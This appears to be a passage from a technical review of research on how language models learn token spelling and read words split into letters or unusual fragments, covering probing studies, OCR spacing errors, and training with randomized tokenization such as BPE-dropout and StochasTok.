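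Kaushal and Mahowald considered several ways in which a model could learn letters. One is that very common words might sometimes appear spelled out, as in "t h e". Their probes should then do best on common tokens, but they did slightly worse on them. Itzhak and Levy found the opposite with their own probe, so the effect of frequency is unclear. Alphabetical lists could also teach a model first letters, but Kaushal and Mahowald's probes detected first letters only slightly more often than second letters (95.2% against 94.5%).

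Some letters can be predicted from a word's grammatical role. About 12% of English words contain a "y", but 85% of adverbs do, so a model that has learned which words are adverbs can predict that they contain a "y". A probe given only grammatical information, such as the part of speech, scored 61.2 at best, compared with 49.7 for one given random vectors. Grammar therefore leaves most of GPT-J's letter knowledge unexplained.

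Kaushal and Mahowald's main proposal is that models learn spelling because tokenizers split the same word in different ways. The GPT tokenizer has a single token for "dictionary" after a space but produces d·ictionary without one. The plural becomes d·iction·aries or ␣diction·aries, and the misspelling "dicionary" becomes d·icion·ary. Kaushal and Mahowald estimated that a long word, with its variants and misspellings, has over 200 different tokenizations in a large sample of text. A model could learn separately that each of these sequences refers to the same word, but learning the letters of each token would be a more general solution because it would also work for splits that were not in the training data. If they are right, this would help explain why models can read t·a·b·l·e.

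To test the idea, the researchers trained word vectors with CBOW, an older method that predicts a word from its neighbours. The letter probes scored 63.2 with GPT-J's normal tokenization and 66.0 when 5% of words were split at random. With 50% split, the score fell to 62.3, perhaps because each token then occurred too rarely in the small training text. The experiment shows that varied splitting can modestly increase the letter information in the vectors. It doesn't show that a model uses this information to interpret unfamiliar splits, and CBOW can't learn to join pieces in sequence because it ignores the order of the neighbours.

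### Whether the model uses this information

A probe can detect letters that the model never uses. In a LessWrong post, two researchers signing as MW and JB addressed this by altering GPT-J's embeddings. For each letter, they found a direction w that distinguishes tokens beginning with that letter from the rest. Choosing the direction closest to a token's embedding e gave the right first letter for 98.7% of tokens. When prompted, GPT-J named the first letter correctly for 96.7%.

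They then removed the direction of the correct letter from the embedding. In a second version, they subtracted it twice, which reverses it:

e − 2 (e · w / |w|²) w

After removal, GPT-J still named the right letter for about 94.5% of the tokens. This may be because most embeddings point slightly away from the directions of all the wrong letters, so the right letter can still be the best match when its score is zero. After reversal, GPT-J was wrong for 25.2% of tokens, and in 91% of those cases it named another letter of the same token, usually the second. General damage to the embedding would be unlikely to cause such specific errors, so the model seems to use these directions. It must also have other information, since it still answered correctly for three quarters of the tokens after reversal.

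Later letters in a token are harder to read from its embedding. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) asked four models to spell tokens of at least five letters. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4% correctly, while Amber, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, spelled 58.9% correctly. In three of the models, a probe could read the first letter from the embedding with over 80% accuracy, but its accuracy fell with each later letter. While a model was spelling a word, the next letter became much easier to read partway through the network, a little before the middle in Llama 3.

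Hiraoka and Inui conclude that the middle and late layers reconstruct most of the spelling. However, a probe should find a letter in the late layers wherever the information came from, because the model is about to write that letter. They also trained the probe on fewer than 20,000 tokens for most models, so it might have missed information that the network can extract from the embedding.

### Training models on text without normal spelling

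Sato and Sasano trained new models, changing one part of the training at a time, because probing a finished model can't show how it learned which letters its tokens contain. Most of their experiments used nanoGPT, a 12-layer model, and about 10 billion tokens of web text.

Sato and Sasano also used a probe to predict whether a token contained a given letter, but they corrected a flaw in the earlier test. Long tokens are more likely than short ones to contain any particular letter, so a probe can do fairly well just by detecting length. They therefore matched the distribution of lengths between tokens with the letter and tokens without it. This lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 84.0% for GPT-J and from 69.6% to 66.7% for their own nanoGPT, compared with 50% for guessing.

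They altered the training text in two ways:

- **Fixed random spellings.** Each vocabulary item received one random spelling and kept it throughout. "She dreams she is dreaming" became "wij gkaswd wij dj qwdmfans". The grammar and the meaning of the sentence survive, but "dreams" and "dreaming" no longer look related.
- **Random letters.** Every letter changed at random each time, so the two occurrences of "she" became "xwe" and "dmj". Only word lengths, capitals and punctuation remained.

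They trained models on each text with a BPE tokenizer and with whole words as tokens. The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent.

| Tokens | Normal text | Fixed random spellings | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | 66.7 | 53.8 | 58.2 |
| Whole words | 61.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

When tokens are whole words, a model can learn their letters only if spelling is related to how words are used. Assigning words fixed random spellings removes that relationship, and accuracy falls to chance. Surprisingly, accuracy was 58.2% with BPE on random letters. That text contains no real words, meaning or grammar, so some information about the letters must have come from the tokenizer.

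Kaushal and Mahowald propose that models learn a word's letters from the different ways the word is split into tokens. The model could not have learned the letters of longer words this way, because those words hardly ever recur in random text. Varied splitting may still contribute in normal text, but tokenization also conveys spelling in at least one other way.

### Four sources of letter knowledge

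Sato and Sasano then tried to isolate four sources. The table compares the probe's accuracy with and without each one.

| Source | Tokens tested | With source | Without source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of BPE merges | 1–3 letters, random text | 62.4 | 50.1 |
| Spelling patterns within words | up to 3 letters, normal text | 80.3 | 50.1 |
| Similar meanings of words that share a letter pair | whole words | 61.2 | 57.3–57.8 |
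| Grammatical endings | whole words | 61.2 | 57.3–58.2 |

The differences can't be added up or read as shares of a total, because the experiments used different tokens and texts. The main model was also more accurate on short tokens, with 80.4% accuracy for tokens of up to three letters and 62.3% for those of seven or more.

The first source follows from how BPE works. Suppose the text contains "abcd" after a space. If BPE merges "b" and "c" before "c" and "d", the tokenizer may produce ␣a·bcd. If it merges "c" and "d" first, it may produce ␣ab·cd. The split depends on the letters on both sides, so a token's letters affect which tokens can appear next to it. A model that learns which tokens follow one another therefore learns something about their letters.

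To test this, the researchers built a tokenizer with every possible string of one to three letters and a shuffled order of merges. They trained one model on random text split by this tokenizer. For a second model, they replaced each token with a random one of the same length, which removed any effect of the merges on neighbouring tokens. The probe's accuracy fell from 62.4% on the first model to chance on the second. The results by position also fit the explanation. The tokenizer always joined a space to the following letter first, so that letter had no influence on later cuts, and the probe could not detect it (49.8% accuracy). The probe detected the third letter of such tokens, which is next to the cut, with 90.6% accuracy.

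To study spelling patterns, they cut normal text into groups of three letters, as in ␣ent·erp·ris·e, without merges. English spelling restricts what can follow a group. For example, "ck" and "tch" usually come after a short vowel. Accuracy was 80.3% for groups inside a word but 50.1% for groups at the start, which have no earlier letters in the word to restrict them.

Spelling patterns may not explain the whole difference. Some later groups are endings such as "ing", whose grammatical role could also reveal their letters. The chance-level result for first groups is also odd, because a model that predicts the next token learns what tends to follow "␣ent", and this should reveal something about the letters in "␣ent". The contrast is strong evidence that position in the word matters, but weaker evidence that spelling rules are the only reason.

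The third source includes groups such as "slip", "slide" and "slope", which share both letters and a sense of sliding. If their embeddings are similar, a probe that has learned that "slip" contains an "l" may guess that "slide" does too. The researchers prevented this by never splitting words with the same pair of letters, such as "sl", between training and testing. Accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points. But this also keeps many forms of the same word, such as "dream" and "dreams", from being split between the two sets, so the drop may not come from links between sound and meaning. Itzhak and Levy's scores fell by much more when they removed related words.

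To test the role of grammar, the researchers stripped endings such as the plural "-s" and the adverbial "-ly" from the training text. This lowered accuracy by 3.0 to 3.9 points compared with whole-word tokens. But the paper also describes these models as using a BPE tokenizer. If they did, the right baseline is 66.7%, and the drop is 8.5 to 9.4 points.

None of these tests rules out that models learn spelling from direct instruction. Web text contains word lists and spelling rules, which Sato and Sasano acknowledge they didn't fully control for. Their model also scores much lower than GPT-J on the same probe of letter knowledge (66.7% against 84.0%), so larger models could learn letters from sources that contribute little in a small one.

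### Skills that appear late and suddenly

A model can't necessarily use a letter that is detectable in an embedding. In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Rușeti and colleagues (2025) trained small models directly on 19 tasks. Seven involve rearranging or replacing whole words, and 12 involve manipulating letters, such as removing every "r" from a sentence or reversing each word. The title refers to counting the "r"s in "strawberry", which many models have done incorrectly.

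The words in their main experiments were random strings of four, six or eight letters, in vocabularies of 256 to 32,768 words. Each word was a single token with no meaning or grammar, so most of the sources that Sato and Sasano identified were absent. A model could learn a word's letters only from tasks in which the word and its letters appeared together.

The models learned the word tasks fairly easily, but their accuracy on the letter tasks stayed near zero for a long time and then rose abruptly. Larger vocabularies and longer words delayed the rise. The table shows when the rise began for four-letter words, in thousands of training steps. The last column is for models with an added module that gives them the letters of each token.

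| Vocabulary | Model parameters | Standard model | With letters supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 10 million | over 750 | 77 |
| 8,192 | 45 million | 180 | 53 |
| 8,192 | 150 million | 81 | 20 |
| 16,384 | 10 million | over 750 | 110 |
| 16,384 | 45 million | 260 | 53 |
| 16,384 | 150 million | 110 | 45 |

Cosma and colleagues explain the delay with percolation theory, which describes how a network suddenly becomes connected once it has enough links. Here the links are between words and their letters. The theory predicts that the number of steps needed grows with the square root of the vocabulary size, so doubling the vocabulary should multiply the number of steps by about 1.41. The factors for the two larger models are close to this, at 1.44 and 1.36.

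Part of the suddenness comes from the scoring, which required the whole answer to be correct. A sentence had 16 words, or 64 letters if each word had four. If a model gets each letter right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all 64 right about 0.1% of the time. Raising its accuracy on each letter to 99% increases that to 53%, so steady progress on single letters would look like a jump. Cosma and colleagues acknowledge that exact scoring affects the curves, but they cite earlier work in which less strict measures changed at the same point. In Sato and Sasano's experiment, by contrast, the probe's accuracy was already 61.4% at the first checkpoint and rose gradually to 66.7%.

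The effect of vocabulary size may not carry over to large models. Standard small models also failed to learn the letter tasks from Wikipedia sentences with the GPT-2 and Llama 2 tokenizers, and Cosma and colleagues expect larger vocabularies to make the tasks harder to learn. But among Hiraoka and Inui's four models, Amber had the smallest vocabulary (32,000 tokens) and spelled far worse than Llama 3 (128,256 tokens). The models also differ in many other ways, including their training data, and those differences evidently can outweigh vocabulary size.

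### Spelling a word and assembling one

To spell "table", a model must produce five letters from the word's vector. Recognising t·a·b·l·e is the reverse task, in which the model starts with five letter vectors and must produce something close to the vector for "table". The embedding of "table" isn't part of the input when the word arrives as letters, so finding a "b" in that embedding doesn't show that the early layers can produce the word's vector from its letters. Hiraoka and Inui describe spelling as the inverse of detokenization, and they studied only spelling.

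A model can know which letters its tokens contain with little ability to join tokens into words, and vice versa. Sato and Sasano's whole-word model acquired some letter knowledge although it never had to join several tokens into a word. A model could also learn that po·or means "poor" without learning which letters either piece contains. Llama counted letters better when it received words as letter tokens, which suggests that a model may understand a word well but have trouble accessing its letters.

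Several studies connect the two abilities in theory. Kaushal and Mahowald propose that learning which letters tokens contain would let a model interpret new splits, but they tested only whether models learn the letters. Jain and colleagues consider an understanding of text below the token level necessary for handling re-split prompts. They measured how well models handled these prompts as training went on, but not what the models had learned about letters at each stage.

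Gemma-2-9B spelled nearly all words correctly in Xiong and colleagues' tests, and Yang and colleagues recovered nearly all of its normal tokens from letter tokens. This fits the idea that the two skills are connected, but a single strong model could have learned them separately.

The tasks in *The Strawberry Problem* come closest to a direct comparison, because some of them run in both directions. In one version of the reversal task, the model receives "Strawberries" and must write "seirrebwartS", and in the other it receives the reversed letters and must write the original word. Cosma and colleagues report only averages over all the letter tasks, which don't show whether models learn both directions at the same time. Separate curves for each direction would show this, but producing the right token for a random string is still easier than using a word's meaning.

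A stronger test would measure how well one ordinary model spells words and how well it recognizes the same words from separate letter tokens. If recognizing them depends on letter knowledge, the model should recognize words it can't spell less often than words it can, even when the two groups are matched for length and frequency. Researchers could then train two otherwise identical models, give only one the letters of its tokens, and check whether that model also reads words split into letters better.

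## Scanning errors, stray spaces and deliberate splitting in training data

A model might also learn to read broken words because its training text contains them. Scanning, PDF extraction and careless typing put spaces inside words, and some researchers split words on purpose during training. Deliberate splitting makes models more tolerant of unusual tokens. Accidental spaces may have done the same for large language models, but this is still a conjecture.

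### How spaces get inside words

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns the image of a page into text. The program uses the width of each gap to decide whether two letters belong to the same word, and worn type or a curved page can cause mistakes. PDF files cause a similar problem, because many of them record the position of each character but not the spaces. Letter-spaced print, which is common in headings and was used for emphasis in older German books, is harder still. A program that treats every wide gap as a space will produce "C O N T E N T S" from a heading like this.

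*Fast Whitespace Correction with Encoder-Only Transformers* (Bast, Hertel and Walter, 2023) lists OCR, imperfect PDF extraction and typing as sources of spacing errors. Its example, "whi te space correctio nwithTransf or mers", has both missing and stray spaces. In its test passages from scientific papers on arXiv, 38% of those produced by OCR and 36% of those extracted from PDF files had at least one spacing error.

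We can infer little from these figures about how many words are broken, since a passage is counted even if it has only one stray space. The figures also don't measure how often broken words occur in the mix of web pages, books and papers used to train a language model. But even a very low rate could matter. Llama 3.1 was trained on about 16 trillion tokens. If one token in a million belonged to a letter-spaced word, the training data would have contained about 16 million such tokens, enough for three million five-letter words.

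Tong and colleagues found that several models did worst on words with intermediate levels of spacing. This suggests that scanning errors are not the main source of models' ability to read split words. Scanning errors usually leave a word in a few pieces, as in "Transf or mers", so models that learned mainly from them should read partly spaced words better than fully spaced ones. Letter-spaced print fits the result better because it always produces the same string for a given word.

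Neither kind of error gives a model direct training on letter tokens, so the model would still have to apply what it learned from "t a b l e" to t·a·b·l·e.

Bast and colleagues also trained models to restore spacing, using 108 million paragraphs. They removed every space from 10% of the paragraphs, put a space between all characters in another 10%, and added and deleted spaces at random in the rest. Their 38-million-parameter model predicts whether to keep each character, delete it or put a space before it. On Wikipedia text with spelling errors and no spaces, it scored 99.3 out of 100 for correct changes.

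That result is relevant to text with a single space after every letter, because such text holds no more information about word boundaries than text with no spaces. It implies that strings with two possible readings, such as "n o w h e r e" ("nowhere" or "now here"), are either uncommon in ordinary sentences or usually settled by context. But this model was built only to repair spacing, so its success doesn't show that a general language model learns the same skill from occasional errors.

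### Why OCR text can do damage

Scanning errors can also make a model worse. *An Assessment of the Impact of OCR Noise on Language Models* (Todorov and Colavizza, 2022) compares pairs of identical models, one trained on OCR text and the other on a corrected version of the same documents. The texts were in Dutch, English, French and German, and the models ranged from simple word counts to BERT.

For each word, they found the k words with the most similar vectors in each model and measured how many appeared in both lists:

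overlap = (number of shared neighbours) / k

If each list has ten words and they share five, the overlap is 50%. In French, where OCR got 19% of words wrong, the best models had an overlap above 80% when the lists covered the closest 5% of the vocabulary. In German, where the estimated error rate was 81%, the overlap reached 80% only when the lists covered 55% of the vocabulary. Two random lists of that length would already overlap by 55%.

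Todorov and Colavizza conclude that OCR errors are a significant obstacle to language modelling. Some of the difference they found between models trained on OCR output and on clean text may come from the models' random starting points, which can make even two neural models trained on the same clean text diverge. The researchers averaged three runs of each model but don't report how much the runs differed.

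The study measured damage to the vectors of intact words, so its results are compatible with the tolerance for broken words found later. When a scanner turns "information" into "infor mation", the model loses one example of the intact word and gains one of the broken form. The largest corpus had only about 16 million characters, so each lost example mattered. In trillions of tokens, a common word still appears intact very often, and the broken examples may do little harm. The study didn't test whether the models trained on OCR text handled broken words better.

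### Skipping merges at random

Researchers can expose a model to split words without changing the text. BPE-dropout, which Zheng and colleagues used to test finished models, began as a training method. *BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) illustrates it with the word "unrelated".

In the paper's example, normal BPE starts with the nine letters of "unrelated" and forms "re", "at", "ed", "un", "ated", "rel", "related" and finally the whole word. With BPE-dropout, the program ignores each available merge with probability p at every step and applies the highest-ranked merge that remains. If it has formed "re" and "at" but then ignores the merge of "e" and "d", it may join "at" and "e" into "ate" and later form "relate". If it also keeps ignoring the merge of "u" and "n", it can end with u·n·relate·d. The next time the word occurs, the result may be un·rel·ated or the whole word.

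The researchers trained translation models this way, usually with p = 0.1, and tested them on normal tokens. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The score rose from 30.8 to 33.0 for Vietnamese to English and from 27.4 to 28.0 for English to German.

The benefit shrank as the training data grew. With 250,000 English–French sentence pairs, random splitting on both sides raised the score from 26.9 to 28.4. With 16 million pairs, splitting only the English input raised it from 34.4 to 34.8, while splitting the French output as well lowered it to 33.7.

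Provilkov and colleagues also report gains of up to 2 BLEU on noisy input, even with large training sets. But a high p ruined the translations, because models trained on text split nearly into letters could not handle normal tokens.

### Splitting finished tokens

Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *StochasTok*, deliberately split tokens in the training data. Their program first tokenizes the text normally, then picks a token at random and replaces it with two tokens that spell the same string, if the vocabulary contains such a pair. The number of attempts is p times the number of tokens in the text, so with p = 0.1, a 500-token text gets 50 attempts.

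If the program picks "unrelated", it might produce un·related. If it later picks "related", it might produce un·rel·ated, and a further split could give u·n·rel·ated. If it picks a single letter, nothing changes. The method uses only tokens the model already has, so researchers can apply it to a finished model as well as a new one.

Complete separation into letters is rare. From the distribution of splits that Steger and colleagues derive, the chance that a token in a long text receives at least n splits is roughly

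(p / (1 + p))ⁿ

The word "table" needs four splits to become t·a·b·l·e. That would happen about once in 15,000 occurrences with p = 0.1 and about once in 80 with p = 0.5. Some splits can't occur. Steger and colleagues give the example of re·vol·ution, which the program can't produce because neither "revol" nor "volution" is a token.

Sims and colleagues trained a 50-million-parameter model on web text using StochasTok with p = 0.1, and compared it with models trained on normal tokens or with BPE-dropout. They then fine-tuned each model with normal tokens on questions such as which word contains "ec" or which is longest. The StochasTok model soon answered almost perfectly, the normally trained one never reached high accuracy, and the BPE-dropout model fell in between. The random splits did not lower scores on standard language benchmarks.

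Random splits worked even when they were introduced late in training. After 30,000 steps of normal training, 2,000 more steps with random splits were enough for the model to give nearly perfect answers, but 2,000 more steps on normal tokens were not.

These questions test spelling more than reading, but two other results are directly relevant to split words. When the researchers gave the model six tokenizations of "The chef sighed and put the", it continued five of them with "dish on the table". The normally trained model's continuations varied from "knife in his mouth" to fragments of other sentences.

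They also measured the distances between the hidden states for different splits of the same word, and divided each by the average distance between different words, a control that Xiong and colleagues' similarity experiment lacked. The hidden states for a word's different splits moved closer together from layer to layer in the model trained with random splits, but not in the normally trained model.

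Kaplan and colleagues found that the much larger Llama 2 forms whole words from unusual fragments. A small model may therefore need training on deliberately split words to do what a large one learns from ordinary text.

### Two models that differ only in their training splits

Steger and colleagues compared two models with the same 50-million-parameter design, one trained on normal tokens and the other on random splits at p = 0.5. The table gives perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Lower is better, but only values in the same column are comparable, because small pieces are often easier to predict than whole words.

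| Training | Normal text | 0.1 splits per token | 0.5 splits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal tokens | 29.8 | 98.1 | 474.7 |
| Random splits | 53.1 | 43.9 | 30.3 |

Random splits in the training data made the model worse at predicting normal text, partly because it had learned to assign probability to unusual tokens as well as normal ones. They also made the same model far better at predicting text split into pieces.

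The effect on answers was smaller. On ARC-Easy, the normally trained model's score fell from 37.8% to 27.2% when the researchers re-split the text, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The other model's score fell only from 33.0% to 31.2%. On COPA, where guessing gives 50%, the normally trained model's score fell from 66% to 49% and the other's from 61% to 59%. Both models had learned from ordinary web pages, so any typos and stray spaces in those pages did not make the normally trained model robust at this size.

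The researchers also tested both models on TokSuite's altered texts after re-splitting those texts at random. The model trained on random splits did better on text with OCR errors (38.1% against 23.8%) and spaced styling (22.5% against 10.0%). This hints that training on varied splits might also help when the text itself is altered.

This evidence is weak, though. The scores are consistent with 8 and 5 correct answers out of 21 on OCR errors, and 9 and 4 out of 40 on spaced text, so the models may differ by only a few questions. Neither category is among the gains that Steger and colleagues highlight for altered text that kept its normal tokenization, so the model may just have handled the re-splitting better.

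### Teaching a finished model to accept other splits

Fine-tuning can have a much larger effect. Steger and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on 10,000 of the spelling questions. After training on normal tokens, the model answered 94.0% correctly, but its accuracy fell by 29.8 points when they re-split the questions at random. With StochasTok training, the fall was 11.7 points at p = 0.1 and 0.5 points at p = 0.5, while accuracy on normal questions stayed at about 95%.

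The training and test questions were of the same six types, so this result is a best case. It shows that a model can learn to handle varied splits in a familiar task, but not that it can learn to read split text in general.

A few re-split examples in the prompt help even without training. Using StochasTok to re-split the ten solved examples given to the base version of Llama-3.1-8B raised its accuracy on re-split spelling questions by 11.5 points, to 81.8%. Ten examples are unlikely to teach a model how to assemble words, so they probably helped it apply an ability it already had. Accuracy on normal questions also rose, by 3.8 points, so part of the gain was more general.

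### From English to 27 languages

Ghosh and Jyothi studied whether such training in one language helps in others. Their study covers 27 languages, including Arabic, Basque, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Swahili, Thai and many European languages. As the text was split more finely, Qwen3-8B's performance stayed fairly stable in English, French, Portuguese and Russian but declined more in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian. The researchers link this difference to how much text in each language a model has learned from. More text would contain more broken words, but it would also make the model better at the language in general.

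They also report that heavier fragmentation under normal tokenization is associated with greater sensitivity to other splits. Each additional token per word cut the odds of a correct answer to about a third of their previous value in English and 38% in Chinese, but only to 86% in Italian and 87% in Basque. They give a significance test only for English. Each comparison is between questions in the same language, so the results don't establish that more fragmented languages are more sensitive to other splits.

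The role of familiar tokens is clearer in some languages excluded from the main analysis. Qwen's tokenizer normally splits text in these languages almost into single characters, while Gemma's keeps larger pieces. The table gives percent accuracy on science questions, first with normal tokens and then with character tokens.

| Language | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 57.7 → 53.0 | 65.6 → 47.0 |
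| Kannada | 47.4 → 43.8 | 56.7 → 39.6 |
| Telugu | 42.7 → 42.0 | 44.8 → 36.0 |

Qwen's performance drops only slightly because its input hardly changes. This suggests that splitting a language into small pieces does less harm when a model has always received it that way, but it isn't evidence that Qwen can adapt to new splits.

Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned the model on 1,116 English science questions and tested it in all the languages. In the most varied version, the model received 30 copies of each question. Of every ten copies, one was in normal tokens, one was in character tokens and eight were split into progressively smaller pieces. A control model received all 30 copies in normal tokens. The starting scores are those of Qwen3-8B.

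| Fine-tuning | Normal tokens | Random splits | Character tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 | 71.8 | 66.0 |
| 30 copies in normal tokens | 81.2 | 73.7 | 67.9 |
| 30 copies in varied splits | 81.8 | 74.8 | 69.2 |

The gains carried over from English to the other languages. But repeating the questions in normal tokens was enough to produce 1.9 of the 3.2 points gained on character tokens, and varied splits added only 1.3. The model lost 16.0% of its accuracy with character tokens before fine-tuning and 15.5% after it, while the loss with random splits stayed at about 8.6%. The model became better at the questions in every form but scarcely more robust, so the researchers go too far in calling the method an effective remedy.

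The training may have been too weak to have a larger effect. Its learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the model, was one fortieth of the rate Steger and colleagues used. With one copy per question, the published settings imply fewer than 100 updates, so it is not surprising that training on single copies gave almost the same scores with character tokens as with normal tokens.

### How to test the OCR explanation

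Random splits leave the string unchanged, so models trained with them can't show whether natural stray spaces created the ability to read spaced-out text. To test that, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different versions of one corpus.

One version of the training data would have its spacing repaired. Bast and colleagues' tool processes 213 kilobytes per second on one graphics processor, so repairing ten gigabytes would take about 13 hours. Other versions would add broken words to the repaired text at several known rates, some with one or two stray spaces and some with a space after every letter. Another version would keep the repaired text but split its tokens at random. Each word should appear intact equally often in all versions, because otherwise the damage that Todorov and Colavizza found could hide a benefit.

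The repair tool would miss some errors and might join letters that someone had spaced on purpose. Comparing corpora with several rates of added errors is therefore safer than comparing a supposedly clean corpus with a dirty one. The researchers would also need models of several sizes, since a 50-million-parameter model may fail for lack of capacity regardless of its training text.

Some words should never appear broken up in the training data, so that the test can show whether a model has learned a general way of joining letters or has only memorised particular spaced spellings. The test should also include words split into letter tokens without spaces, such as t·a·b·l·e, because training on stray spaces might help a model read spaced-out text without helping it read letter tokens.

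If the model trained on repaired text reads spaced words as well as the others, models can learn to do so without stray spaces in their training data. If it is much less accurate, and the other models' accuracy rises steadily with the rate of added errors, accidental exposure would become a much more convincing explanation. Researchers would still need to know how often such errors occur in real training corpora, since a rate that works in the experiment could be far higher than scanning produces.
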